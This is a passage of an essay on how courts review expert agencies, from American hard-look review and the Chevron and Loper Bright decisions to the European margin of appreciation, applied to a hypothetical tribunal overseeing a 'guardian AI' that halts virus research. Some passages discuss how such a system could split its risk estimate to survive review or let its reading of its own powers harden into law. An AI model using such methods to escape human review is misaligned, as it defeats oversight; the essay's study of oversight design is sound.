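The judges found other gaps. The EPA had made a 10% adjustment for the effect of leaded fuel without explaining the figure. It had dropped some readings from a Chrysler car on the grounds that parts other than the converter had malfunctioned, although cars in ordinary use malfunction too. General Motors had done little testing of the best kind of converter, so the EPA took the raw emissions of a General Motors engine and assumed that converters tested mainly on Fords would work equally well on it. The forecast rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General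 Motors car, with no estimate of its margin of error.

Generalist judges could find these flaws knowing little more than that machines wear out, because other people had already done most of the technical analysis. The EPA had published its calculations, though only after announcing its decision. The companies had engineers who could find errors in the calculations and a strong motive to look for them. The Academy supplied an independent figure for comparison.

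The judges could not tell who was right in one dispute. The EPA treated 200 hours of running an engine in a laboratory as equal to 4,000 miles of driving, which assumed a certain engine speed. The companies said the high temperatures showed that the engine had run faster than that, and the EPA answered that a heavy load could have caused them. The court ruled against the EPA because the agency had to show that its method was reliable.

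Leventhal justified placing the burden there by comparing the two possible mistakes. According to the Academy, a year's delay would add little pollution, whereas a wrong refusal could disrupt an industry that supported about one American job in seven. The threshold *R*/(*R* + *W*) rests on the same comparison. Unlike in the laboratory's case, however, the estimate of harm came from the Academy and not from the agency under review, so the EPA could not make its decision harder to overrule by exaggerating the danger.

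The court sent the case back for 60 days of further work, with some cross-examination, without finding that the cars would fail or granting the delay. Bazelon agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He wrote that he did not know enough about "dynamometer extrapolations, deterioration factor adjustments, and the like" to say whether the EPA's statistics were valid. He would have sent the case back solely because the companies had no chance to challenge the EPA's method before the agency decided. If the law's deadline left no time for that, he would have extended the deadline by perhaps 30 days.

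### Four rulings from the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court largely ruled out Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a case about licensing nuclear power plants. It held that judges may not impose procedures beyond those that a statute requires or the agency has adopted (Hammond 2024, *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*). The justices feared that agencies would otherwise hold something like a full trial every time, because they could never know which procedures a court might later demand. Under the same rule, the treaty's drafters would have to include a right to cross-examine the guardian AI, because the tribunal could not create one in the middle of the laboratory's case.

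Courts could still use Leventhal's approach. *State Farm* (1983) concerned a rule that new cars must have either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. The road safety agency dropped the whole rule after learning that most manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone, an omission a judge can see without knowing anything about crash physics.

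The case set the standard form of hard look review, in which a court asks whether an agency examined the relevant data and connected that data to its choice. According to *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* (2025), a paper from Harvard Law School, an agency also loses if it "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem" or if its explanation contradicts the evidence it had.

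In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), by contrast, the Supreme Court deferred to an agency's scientific judgment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had decided to assume, when licensing power plants, that permanently storing certain nuclear wastes would have no significant effect on the environment. Bazelon, despite his doubts about reviewing science, wrote the appeals court's opinion striking this down as arbitrary. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

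Elliott (2021) argues in *Retiring “No Look” Judicial Review in Agency Cases Involving Science* that this was a passing remark, which the Court did not need for its result and never explained. Courts have continued to rely on it anyway. The Harvard paper cites a 2024 decision in which the D.C. Circuit gave an "extreme degree of deference" to an agency's scientific data, statistics and modelling. Taken literally, the rule requires judges to defer most when the agency is also partly guessing.

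In *Seven County* (2025), the Supreme Court extended deference to agencies' decisions about what they must study. According to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway in the Uinta Basin, an oil region in Utah. The D.C. Circuit said that the Board's environmental study should have covered related projects at either end of the line, including oil drilling and refining. The Supreme Court disagreed, 8–0. It wrote that the principle for reviewing such studies "can be stated in a word: Deference" (quoted by the law firm Sidley). The title of Glicksman's (2025) response, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, remarks that sweeping deference had become a bedrock principle "all of a sudden". A year earlier, the Court had ended Chevron deference to agencies on the meaning of statutes.

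The tribunal should be careful about borrowing this rule. The American law on environmental studies only requires agencies to study a project's consequences, and they may approve the project however bad those are. Deferring on the study is therefore less risky than deferring on an order that closes down research. The rule would also weaken the most useful part of *State Farm*, the inquiry into what the decision-maker overlooked. If the guardian AI may decide what to consider, the laboratory can hardly complain that the AI never considered tighter containment.

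### What judges do in practice

The Supreme Court decided *State Farm* and *Baltimore Gas* in the same year, and scholars disagree about which one describes what courts do. In *Thin Rationality Review*, Gersen and Vermeule (2016) counted 64 cases since the autumn of 1982 in which the Court decided whether an agency had been arbitrary. Agencies lost five on that ground alone, which gives them a success rate of 92%, or about 88% if three mixed cases count as losses. Gersen and Vermeule conclude that *State Farm* is an outlier and that American law is in "the era of *Baltimore Gas*".

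The record in the appeals courts is more mixed. One study found that agencies won 64% of arbitrariness cases, but about 85% of the cases in that study concerned a single labour agency. The EPA won nearly 80% of its own cases. David Zaring pooled earlier research and found that agencies won about 70% of the time, whichever standard of review the court applied.

Gersen and Vermeule also favor light review. Agencies work with little time and incomplete information, so it can be sensible for them to pick a figure without being able to show that it is the best one. In their view, a court should step in only when an agency has no reason at all, not even a reason for choosing arbitrarily. Their example is *Judulang v. Holder* (2011), in which immigration officials had decided who could apply for relief from deportation by comparing two legal provisions in a way that had nothing to do with whether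 a person deserved to stay.

Hammond, who criticised "super deference" in a 2011 article under the name Meazell, studies how judges reason rather than who wins. She finds that they often quote *Baltimore Gas* and then apply ordinary hard-look review. In *Marsh* (1989), for example, the Supreme Court cited the most-deferential line, then worked carefully through the scientific studies before upholding the agency. Recent lower-court decisions on offshore wind farms and endangered whales follow the same pattern, although she notes at least one court that deferred without showing that the agency had answered its critics.

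Hammond thinks courts should do this. People often attack an agency's science because they dislike its policy, and asking why the agency trusted one study over another helps separate objections to the science from objections to the policy. Judges also translate technical records into language that legislators and the public can read. Hammond cites research on decades of lawsuits over air-quality standards, which found that courts pushed the EPA to produce yardsticks for its own decisions and then used those yardsticks to review it. A tribunal could likewise make the guardian AI commit in advance to a method for measuring risk and ask it to explain any departure.

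The two accounts are compatible. A court can study each record closely and still uphold 92% of decisions, if 92% of them deserve to be upheld. Gersen and Vermeule concede that success rates are weak evidence of how strict courts are, because agencies that expect tough review may prepare stronger cases, and government lawyers choose which defeats to take to the Supreme Court. A careful opinion does not prove that review was meaningful either, since the majority and the dissent in *Ethyl* both wrote careful opinions and reached opposite results.

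### What the judges had to know

The methods that these courts used vary a great deal in how much science they require.

| Method | Example | What the judge had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh conflicting studies | *Ethyl*: highway residents against taxi drivers | Enough epidemiology to tell which study is better |
| Test an assumption against common sense | *International Harvester*: cars that get cleaner with age | Roughly how cars behave |
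| Compare with an independent expert | *International Harvester*: 0.80 against 2.5 | That the other expert is about as good |
| Look for a missing reason | *International Harvester*: the 10% adjustment | How to read the record |
| Look for an ignored option | *State Farm*: airbags | That the option existed, which an opponent can point out |
| Rule against the side with the burden of proof | *International Harvester*: engine speed | Which mistake would do more harm |

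If the decision-maker were a superintelligence, judges could still look for missing reasons and ignored options, but they would probably find fewer. The EPA left gaps because it had 60 days and a limited staff, and a guardian AI would rarely be so rushed. Judges would also learn less from comparing its estimate with an outside expert's. The gap between 0.80 and 2.5 was alarming because the EPA and the Academy were roughly equals. The guardian AI's estimate is at least 200 times the laboratory's, but a system far more able than human scientists would often disagree with them when it was right.

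The law professor Wendy Wagner coined the term "science charade" for passing off policy choices as science. An article from the Civitas Institute warns that agencies may do this more now that courts defer less to them on questions of law. Judges can sometimes catch it without technical knowledge. In a 2023 case that Hammond describes, a fisheries agency lacked data on how many endangered whales lobster fishing killed, so it made assumptions that favoured the whales. The D.C. Circuit struck the decision down, objecting that scientific advisers should not be the ones to "pick whales over people". Hammond thinks the court was badly wrong, because Congress had trusted the agency to handle such gaps. But the judges could at least see that the agency had made a choice, because it had openly defended giving the species the benefit of the doubt. In the same way, the tribunal could ask the guardian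 AI whether 2 in 100 is its best estimate or includes a safety margin.

The Harvard paper suggests further questions that judges can ask without scientific training, such as whether the agency consulted its own experts and whether it justified any departure from their advice. The paper was responding to events at the EPA, which expected to lose almost 23% of its staff while proposing to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. Nobody would doubt a superintelligence's expertise in this way, but the judges could still check whether an order fits the system's own earlier estimates, for instance by asking why it assumed a higher chance of a leak at this laboratory than at a similar one.

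The formula may be the most useful part of *International Harvester* to copy, because it split a forecast into parts that outsiders could challenge separately. Suppose the tribunal orders the guardian AI to do the same. The AI puts the chance that a virus escapes within ten years at 10%, and the chance that an escaped virus starts a pandemic at 20%, for a combined risk of 2 in 100. The laboratory's scientists put them at 0.5% and 2%, for a combined risk of 1 in 10,000. The judges cannot assess the chance of a pandemic after an escape, but they can examine accident records, and they might find the laboratory's 0.5% better supported. Combining that with the AI's 20% gives a risk of 1 in 1,000. With the death tolls assumed earlier, resuming the research would then kill 10,000 people on average and save 20,000. The tribunal could set the order aside while deferring completely to the AI on virology.

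This works only if the two figures reflect how the system reached its estimate. Gersen and Vermeule point out that experts know things they cannot pass on to generalists without distortion, and a superintelligence might have no natural way to divide its estimate into steps that a judge could check. If the tribunal insisted, the system could divide it in more than one way. For example, an escape risk of 4% and a pandemic risk of 50% also multiply to 2 in 100. If the judges then replaced the 4% with the laboratory's 0.5%, resuming the research would kill 25,000 people on average and save 20,000, so the order would stand.

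## What did the end of Chevron deference change?

American judges have deferred to agencies on law as well as on scientific evidence. From 1984 to 2024, they had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even though reading statutes is a judge's ordinary work. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024, and rulings since then give some idea of whether a rule about deference changes what courts decide.

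### Boilers, plants and bubbles

The rule came from *Chevron U. S. A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984), a U.S. Supreme Court case about another part of the Clean Air Act. In 1977 Congress told states with dirty air to require a permit, on strict conditions, before anyone built or modified a "major stationary source" of pollution. The law did not make clear whether a "source" was a whole plant or a single piece of its equipment.

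Suppose a company installs a boiler that emits 150 tons of pollution a year and scraps an old one that emitted the same amount. If each boiler counts as a source, the company needs a permit for the new one. If the whole plant counts as the source, the company can go ahead without one, because the plant's emissions have not risen. Lawyers called this second reading the "bubble", as if a single bubble enclosed all the equipment. In 1980 the EPA rejected the bubble for areas with dirty air, but after a new administration took office the next year, the agency accepted it. Environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for them on the grounds that the bubble did not suit a scheme meant to make the air cleaner.

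Six of the nine Supreme Court justices took part in the decision, and all six voted to reverse. Justice Stevens's opinion set out two steps for judges reviewing an agency's reading of a statute that it administers. They first ask whether Congress has "directly spoken to the precise question at issue". If it has, the court and the agency must both follow what Congress said. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the judges ask only whether the agency's reading is permissible, even if they would have chosen another. Stevens found nothing in the text or the congressional debates that settled whether "source" meant a single boiler or a whole plant. The EPA had argued plausibly that the bubble would encourage companies to replace dirty old equipment, so the Court upheld its reading and did not count the agency's change of position against it.

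Stevens defended the rule partly by arguing that the scheme was technical and, in his words, "Judges are not experts in the field." He also argued that choosing between cleaner air and economic growth is a policy decision, and that agencies answer to a president who answers to voters, while federal judges have no constituency.

The justices who decided *Chevron*, an air-pollution case, do not seem to have thought they were doing anything momentous. Merrill (2014), in *The Story of Chevron*, used Justice Harry Blackmun's papers to show that they were closely divided at first and that nobody paid much attention to the new test. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the two steps appeared in Stevens's sixth draft. A draft from earlier the same day seemed to apply existing law. Stevens reportedly said in the case that when he got confused, he went with the agency. Blackmun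 wrote "Whew!" on the first page of the draft opinion, which Merrill suggests may have been relief at not having to think about the problem any more.

Under the Chevron rule, the tribunal in the laboratory's case would ask if the treaty settles whether "research" includes computer simulations. If the treaty left this open, the guardian AI could choose either reasonable answer and switch to the other the next year. As with Vermeule's case for deference, the argument from expertise would apply to the AI better than the argument from accountability.

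### Herring boats and the best reading

The U.S. Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about a rule for fishing boats. Federal law lets the fisheries agency require boats to carry observers who collect data. Congress had made three groups of boats cover the cost, but not Atlantic herring boats. In 2020 the agency told herring boats to pay for some of their observers anyway, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. Two appeals courts upheld the rule under Chevron. The Supreme Court agreed to consider only whether to keep Chevron, so it did not decide who should pay for the observers.

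Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". It also requires them to defer to agencies on policy and findings of fact, but it does not require deference on law. Roberts rejected the idea that Congress hands a question to an agency whenever it writes an unclear sentence, because often nobody in Congress foresaw the question. When a case involves an unclear statute but no agency, judges work out the best reading. Roberts thought they should do the same when an agency is involved, because "if it is not the best, it is not permissible."

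Judges may still give weight to an agency's reading of a statute. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, a 1944 decision that Roberts reaffirmed, the weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the reading, how sound its reasoning is and how consistently it has held that reading. The reading then has "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". Roberts added that an agency's view may be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

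Skidmore respect works because agencies' readings of statutes vary in care and consistency. A hasty reading that contradicts last year's probably deserves less trust than a careful one that has lasted for decades. The tribunal would learn very little from these signs when reviewing a superintelligence, because its mistaken readings would probably look just as careful as its correct ones.

*Loper Bright* also left a large exception for statutes whose best reading is that Congress wanted the agency to decide. Congress may say so outright, ask the agency to "fill up the details", or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then determine the limits of the agency's discretion and check that it reasoned properly within them, much as in hard look review. For example, Roberts cites a law that requires companies to report defects in nuclear facilities that could create a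 "substantial safety hazard", and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase.

The phrase "serious risk" in the guardian AI's treaty looks very similar. A tribunal applying *Loper Bright* might decide for itself that a serious risk means one above 1 in 100. But if the tribunal read the phrase as giving the AI discretion, the AI would regain most of the power it lost when *Chevron* ended.

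The decision did nothing to reduce deference on facts, so it would not make judges any readier to question the 2-in-100 estimate.

### Roberts and Kagan on what judges know

Roberts thought Chevron was wrong mainly because "agencies have no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities. Courts do." Courts had handled technical statutes before 1984, he said, with help from parties who knew the subject and from the agency itself. He thought deference was perhaps least appropriate in disputes over the extent of an agency's own power.

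Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, answered with examples of questions that statutes leave open. Federal drug law covers any "protein", so somebody has to decide when a chain of amino acids qualifies. "I don't know many judges who would feel confident resolving that issue," she wrote. The Endangered Species Act protects "distinct" populations, which raises the question of whether Washington State's western grey squirrels qualify if they live apart from others of their species but have similar genes. Congress also ordered officials to restore the "natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon, without saying how many tourist flights that allows. Kagan called it "malarkey" to say that courts have special competence in such questions and agencies have none. She thought the questions required knowledge of the subject, experience of running the scheme, or a choice between competing aims.

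Much of the disagreement is about whether any question remains once a judge has used all the ordinary tools of interpretation. Roberts believed that every statute has a single best meaning and that a judge who keeps working will find it. Kagan believed that the legal materials sometimes don't settle the question, and that whoever then answers it is doing biology or making policy. Kagan seems to be right about the squirrels. If Congress never thought about how much genetic difference to require, a judge can't find the answer in the statute. But that does not show that the agency should choose. A legislature might prefer judges to fill the gap because they have no programme to advance.

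Roberts's position would also be weaker if the body under review were a guardian AI. It depends on judges being better at reading law than the body they review, but a superintelligence might well be better at that too.

Kagan also doubted that judges could separate law from fact. In 1944 the Supreme Court deferred to a labour agency's finding that newspaper sellers were "employees". Roberts treated this as deference on how a word applied to particular facts. Kagan replied that agencies and courts define "employee" largely by deciding whether it covers particular jobs. The tribunal would have the same trouble with "serious risk". If it deferred each time the guardian AI called a laboratory's work a serious risk, after a hundred orders the AI would in effect have defined the term.

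She also cited evidence that judges agreed with one another more under Chevron than when they interpreted statutes without deferring, and that Chevron restrained their political preferences. This could be important for an international tribunal, whose judges might come from rival states. A rule of independent judgment frees them from deferring to the guardian AI, but also gives them more room to follow their own governments.

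### Counting wins

The best-known count of Chevron's effects before the Supreme Court overruled it was a 2017 study by the law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker. They hand-coded 1,327 federal appeals decisions from 2003 to 2013 that mentioned Chevron, recording which standard each court applied and whether it accepted the agency's reading. Agencies won 77.4% of the time under Chevron and 56% under Skidmore.

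Some of the 21-point gap may come from how judges choose a standard rather than from deference. If judges cited Chevron only after deciding that the agency was right, agencies would win every case "under Chevron", even if the doctrine had never changed a vote.

Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, found 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright* that engaged with some part of the new approach. They work for the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours strong regulation. Agencies won 52 of the 91 cases (57%), meaning that the court accepted the agency's reading. In a few of those cases, the court still struck down the rule for another reason. The table divides the cases by how the court resolved them.

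| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier Chevron ruling still governs | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The statute is unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The statute gives the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| Best reading, using Skidmore factors | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Best reading, without Skidmore factors | 34 | 19 | 56% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

The published report gives 19% for the unambiguous statutes, but four wins in 19 cases is 21%.

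If these cases were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%. That range is well below 77.4%, so the drop is probably not just chance. But the two studies chose their cases differently, which may explain part of the gap.

Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases where the court found that Congress had delegated discretion, which suggests that they do extremely well once a judge reads a statute as giving them the choice. But these categories partly reflect the result, since judges may find delegated discretion when they already want to uphold the agency, and may find a statute "unambiguous" when they want to strike its reading down.

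Agencies won 53% of the time with Skidmore and 56% without it, so it seems to have made no difference. Goodwin and Holm advise lawyers not to rely on it heavily. But there were only 15 Skidmore cases, so this comparison could easily miss even an effect of 25 percentage points. A few courts used the Skidmore factors against an agency, for example because it had departed from its own past practice.

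Ryan Mulvey, who had been one of the lawyers for the fishing companies, replied the following month in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026). He accepted the fall to 57% and welcomed it as evidence that Chevron had encouraged agencies to exceed their powers. Goodwin had called *Loper Bright* "anti-democratic", but Mulvey answered that holding agencies to the words of statutes makes Congress take responsibility for the law.

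Mulvey also disputed Goodwin and Holm's claim that courts must find an ambiguity before they decide a question afresh. He is right that Roberts required no such step. On delegation, Mulvey argued that policing the limits of an agency's discretion demands more legal work from judges than Chevron did. But he conceded that "determined judges" could use supposed delegations to bring back something like Chevron. He also conceded that nobody yet knows how much respect courts owe an agency whose reading rests on technical facts.

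One of his points depends on misreading the 57% as a return to the rate before Chevron. Goodwin and Holm had compared it with the rate under Skidmore, and the only Skidmore study they name covers 2003 to 2013, when Chevron was in force.

The two sides disagree about whether agencies should win less often. The agencies' win rate cannot resolve that disagreement unless someone independently judges which of the 91 readings were right.

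### A century and a half of cases

*Deference Realities* (Stiglitz, 2026) uses a much longer record, about 500,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and federal appeals courts from 1875 to 2020. Edward Stiglitz, a law professor at Cornell, used a language model to pick out about 28,000 in which a court had reviewed an agency's reading of a statute. Law students then read hundreds of cases and recorded whether the court had accepted the agency's view, and Stiglitz used their answers to train a model that classified the rest. Because he did not select cases by whether they cited Chevron, he avoided the main weakness of the earlier counts.

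The study compares three periods. Until 1937, courts mostly read statutes for themselves. From 1937 to 1984, they deferred in some cases, especially where law and fact were hard to separate. In 1941, for example, the Supreme Court accepted an official ruling that a railway with its own mining arrangements was not a "producer" of coal. Chevron made deference the general rule after 1984.

Stiglitz found no consistent link between the deference rule in force and agencies' success in either the Supreme Court or the appeals courts, and this result was clearest for Chevron itself. If such rules decided cases, agencies should have won noticeably more after 1937 and again after 1984.

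He could have missed a real effect in several ways. The most serious is that agencies may grow bolder when they expect deference. Suppose an agency facing strict judges offers only cautious readings and wins 70% of the time. The judges then become more deferential, accepting 85% of its cautious readings and 55% of its bold ones. If half its readings are now bold, it still wins 70% of the time, even though it is doing far more than it used to.

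This would also explain how agencies could win less often after *Loper Bright* even if Stiglitz is right. When agencies wrote many of the rules that reached the courts in those 14 months, they expected deference. If agencies now become more careful, their win rate may recover even though the new doctrine has restrained them.

The courts' membership also changed. The shift after 1937 came as liberal justices replaced conservative ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new rule from that of the new judges. Stiglitz adjusts for some of these changes and calculates best and worst cases for others, but accepts that some doubts may be impossible to resolve.

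Mistakes by the language model could also hide an effect. The model that identified winners scored 0.84 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect. Its answer for the 1941 coal case was uncertain because an AI-written summary described the Court as both rejecting and supporting the agency. If the model mislabelled 15% of wins and 15% of losses, a true difference of 10 points between two periods would appear as 7 points.

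Even allowing for all this, the study is strong evidence against the idea that judges mechanically follow the rule on deference, and other evidence supports the same conclusion. Stiglitz cites research by William Eskridge and Lauren Baer, who found that the Supreme Court used no formal deference test in more than half of the relevant cases from 1983 to 2005. The Court last deferred under Chevron in 2016, eight years before it overruled the case.

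### Why judges might defer anyway

Stiglitz thinks the explanation lies in how courts ordinarily work. Judges have too many cases to decide each one afresh, so in most of them they have a reason to accept the agency's answer, whatever the official standard. In the few cases they care about, the rules are flexible enough to let them reach the result they want. Under Chevron, a judge who disliked an agency's reading could avoid deferring to it by declaring the statute clear at the first step.

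Judges have sometimes admitted that workload matters. In a 1904 decision that favoured leaving some legal questions to an agency, Justice Brown warned that courts would otherwise be "flooded" with cases. Blackmun's "Whew!" may have expressed a similar feeling.

If Stiglitz is right, anyone who wants less deference should look at judges' resources before rewriting the doctrine. He proposes studying two expansions of those resources, in law clerks in 1930 and in judgeships in 1978. A judge with more help or fewer cases can read more of the record and has less need to take the agency's word. If lack of time produces deference, agencies should have lost more often after each expansion, even though the doctrine had stayed the same.

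The added clerks are a cleaner test than the new judges because they add hours without changing who votes. New judges also bring their own opinions, so a change after 1978 could reflect those opinions as much as the extra hours. Even with clerks, agencies might respond to closer scrutiny by becoming more careful, which would again hide the effect in their win rate.

The guardian AI's tribunal could easily run short of time. In the earlier example, losing parties appealed 555 of the system's 10,000 orders. Suppose those appeals all arrive in one year and each needs three judges for ten working days. If a judge works 220 days a year, the tribunal needs about 76 judges. With 15, each judge would have about two days per appeal. Even if the treaty explicitly forbade deference, a judge with two days to understand a family of viruses would probably adopt most of the system's reasoning.

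The states could pay for 76 judges and hundreds of clerks. That would help with questions that people can answer given enough time, such as what "research" means or whether the laboratory's safety records support a finding of past leaks. It would help much less with the 2-in-100 estimate, because extra readers might follow the argument no better than the first ones did. The American judges who gained clerks in 1930 were reviewing human agencies, whose work another intelligent person could check with enough effort.

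A strict ban on deference might do harm on such questions, because judges who overturn orders merely because they disagree with them overturn far more correct orders than mistaken ones. Judges who recognized this danger would have good reason to defer without saying so.

Quiet deference is harder to notice than the kind *Chevron* allowed. A judge who deferred at *Chevron*'s second step told readers that the agency's reading might not be the best one. Under a rule like *Loper Bright*'s, a tribunal that took its answer from the guardian AI would have to present it as its own best reading of the treaty. If later tribunals treated that ruling as binding, the AI's reading of its own powers would become settled law, and the judgment would not show where that reading came from.

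## How much room do European and international courts leave to those they review?

A tribunal created by treaty would resemble an international court more than an American one, because its parties would include sovereign states. The best-known court of this kind is the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints that a state has broken the European Convention on Human Rights. It leaves states some room for choice, called the margin of appreciation, which varies from case to case. Its reasons for leaving this room are quite different from the American argument that agencies know more than judges.

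### A schoolbook and the "vital forces"

In 1971 the publisher Richard Handyside printed 20,000 copies of a Danish handbook for pupils aged 12 to 18, with a section on sex. The police seized hundreds of copies, and an English court convicted him under the obscenity laws. The Convention protects free expression but allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" to protect morals, so someone had to decide whether the seizure and conviction were necessary.

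In the *Handyside case* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights chose a standard of review between two opposite proposals. The British government wanted the Court to check only that the English courts had acted reasonably and in good faith. Some members of the Commission, a body that then screened complaints, wanted the judges to read the book at issue and decide for themselves. The Court left the first assessment to national authorities, because of their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries" and because Europe had no common view of morals. It would then ask whether the state's reasons were "relevant and sufficient".

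Britain won by 13 votes to 1, although the handbook circulated freely in most of the Court's member states and no Scottish court had convicted anyone over it. In a scientific dispute, such disagreement would have counted against Britain, as an independent academy's very different figure counted against the Environmental Protection Agency in *International Harvester*. But countries can reasonably differ about morals, while conflicting forecasts of the same car's emissions cannot both be right.

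Later cases made the margin wider for planning, economic policy and other general questions on which people in a democracy reasonably disagree. It is narrower when a law interferes with intimate life, as Northern Ireland's criminal ban on gay sex did when the Court ruled against it in 1981. The margin also depends on how important the right is to the person who complains and how far European states agree with one another.

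### Sleeping under the flight path

*Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003) applied the margin to a technical dispute. Residents near Heathrow Airport complained about a 1993 scheme for night flights, which gave airlines a noise quota to use on a few loud aircraft or more quiet ones. The government relied on a 1992 sleep study, which found that aircraft noise of 80 to 95 decibels outside a house had about a 1 in 75 chance of waking an average person. The residents answered that the World Health Organization's guideline was 60 decibels, and that noise at 80 decibels carries a hundred times as much energy as noise at 60.

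A smaller panel of judges had found for the residents in 2001, noting that the government had not studied people whom aircraft kept from falling asleep in the first place and had commissioned no independent research on the economic value of night flights. The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest panel, reversed that ruling by 12 votes to 5.

The residents and the government disagreed about whether the nights had become louder, and the European Court of Human Rights said it was "not able to make any firm findings on this point". It looked instead at how the government had made its decision and whether residents could move away, neither of which required the judges to understand sleep research. Officials had commissioned studies, published their proposals and invited comments, and each scheme lasted at most five years so that the next could take account of new research. The judges also noted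 that house prices had not fallen, so the 2% to 3% of residents who were unusually sensitive to noise could move without losing money.

But the residents won on another point, by 16 votes to 1. In 1993, British judges could ask whether the scheme was irrational or unlawful, but not whether extra flights were a justified interference with people's homes. The Strasbourg judges held that this review was too narrow to be an effective remedy. They were willing to leave Britain a wide margin themselves, but they expected a body within Britain to consider the question properly. The guardian AI's tribunal might be the only court to hear the laboratory's case. If so, and if its treaty let it set aside only irrational orders, no court would decide whether stopping the research was justified.

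### When parliaments have done the work

The Court has since given more weight to how carefully a country debated a law. Cumper and Lewis, in *Uncertainty, Irony and Subsidiarity*, describe the leading example, *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013). Britain banned all political advertising on television and radio to stop rich groups from buying influence. The ban also applied to an animal rights organisation that wanted to broadcast an advertisement about the treatment of primates. Earlier rulings suggested that such a broad ban was unlawful, but the Court upheld it by a single vote. It relied heavily on the "quality of parliamentary and judicial review", noting that Parliament had examined the ban at unusual length and passed it without dissent.

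Cumper and Lewis worry about minorities who have little influence in parliament, however thorough the debate. When Muslim women challenged Belgium's ban on face veils, the European Court of Human Rights treated the years of debate behind the ban as a reason to uphold it. Sales (2026), in *The Past and the Future of the European Court of Human Rights*, defends the trend towards such deference, arguing that it eases the tension between the Court's rulings and democratic principles. Robert Spano, a former president of the Court, makes this deference conditional in *The future of the European Court of human rights* (2018), saying that states that do not respect the rule of law cannot expect it.

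The judges in *Animal Defenders* were impressed that British politicians who wanted to win elections had every chance to attack the ban and did not. A guardian AI could write a thousand pages of deliberation before every order and answer every objection, but that would not be much like scrutiny by political rivals. When one system writes both the objections and the answers, no opponent has an interest in finding the weak points.

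### Aims and means in the Swiss climate case

In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women argued that their government was exposing them to dangerous heatwaves by doing too little about climate change. The Court held that states have a reduced margin of appreciation in setting their climate aims, because the threat is grave and they have already agreed to become carbon neutral, but a wide margin in choosing how to meet those aims.

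The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland by 16 votes to 1, according to JURIST's *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case* (2024). The judges decided they did not need to settle whether the association's studies criticising Swiss policy were subjective, as the government claimed. A judge could see Switzerland's failings without a climate model. One law set targets up to 2024 and another set targets from 2031, leaving none for the years between. Switzerland had promised to cut emissions by 20% by 2020 but had averaged only about 11% between 2013 and 2020, and it had never calculated how much carbon it could still emit.

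Judge Tim Eicke, who dissented, doubted that courts could assess whether states were keeping their targets up to date with the best available evidence. Seghers (2024), in *Scientific complexity and judicial legitimacy*, replies that the science is "ironclad" and that the Court relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authority hardly anyone disputes. That is a good answer for the broad facts of climate change, but it would not help much where experts disagree. The Swiss government said in August 2024 that its policies already satisfied the judgment, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*.

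### Who would own the margin?

Since 1 August 2021, the Convention's preamble has included a sentence on the margin of appreciation, a change announced in the Council of Europe's *Protocol No. 15 to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2021). Under that sentence, as reproduced in the UK Government's *Protocol Amending Convention Protection Human Rights Fundamental Freedoms* (2025), states have the "primary responsibility" to secure rights and "in doing so they enjoy a margin of appreciation", subject to the Court's supervision.

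The Court usually justifies the margin on the grounds that national authorities answer to voters and know local needs and conditions. Neither reason requires national officials to be cleverer than the judges. The English courts that condemned the schoolbook did not have to be experts on adolescents to receive the margin.

A guardian AI has no claim to democratic legitimacy of this kind, since no electorate can vote it out. Elected parliaments may have ratified its treaty, but they also ratified the Convention, and the Strasbourg judges still treat national policy-makers as having a democratic mandate that the judges lack.

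The AI's claim to local knowledge is harder to judge. It might know more about a country's hospitals and laboratories than any minister, so if the argument is about information, its claim could be stronger than a minister's. But "contact with the vital forces" of a country sounds more like belonging to a society than holding data on it, and a system that restrains many states at once doesn't belong to any of them.

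So a state could claim the margin *against* the guardian AI. In the laboratory's case, it could argue that its own parliament is better placed to decide how much risk is worth taking for earlier vaccines. The tribunal could respect that choice while accepting all the AI's claims about viruses.

States' claim to set their own level of risk is weakest for dangers that cross borders, such as a pandemic. In the Swiss climate case, the court gave climate protection extra weight partly because emissions do harm far beyond a country's borders. This limit matters because states would create a guardian AI mainly to deal with such dangers.

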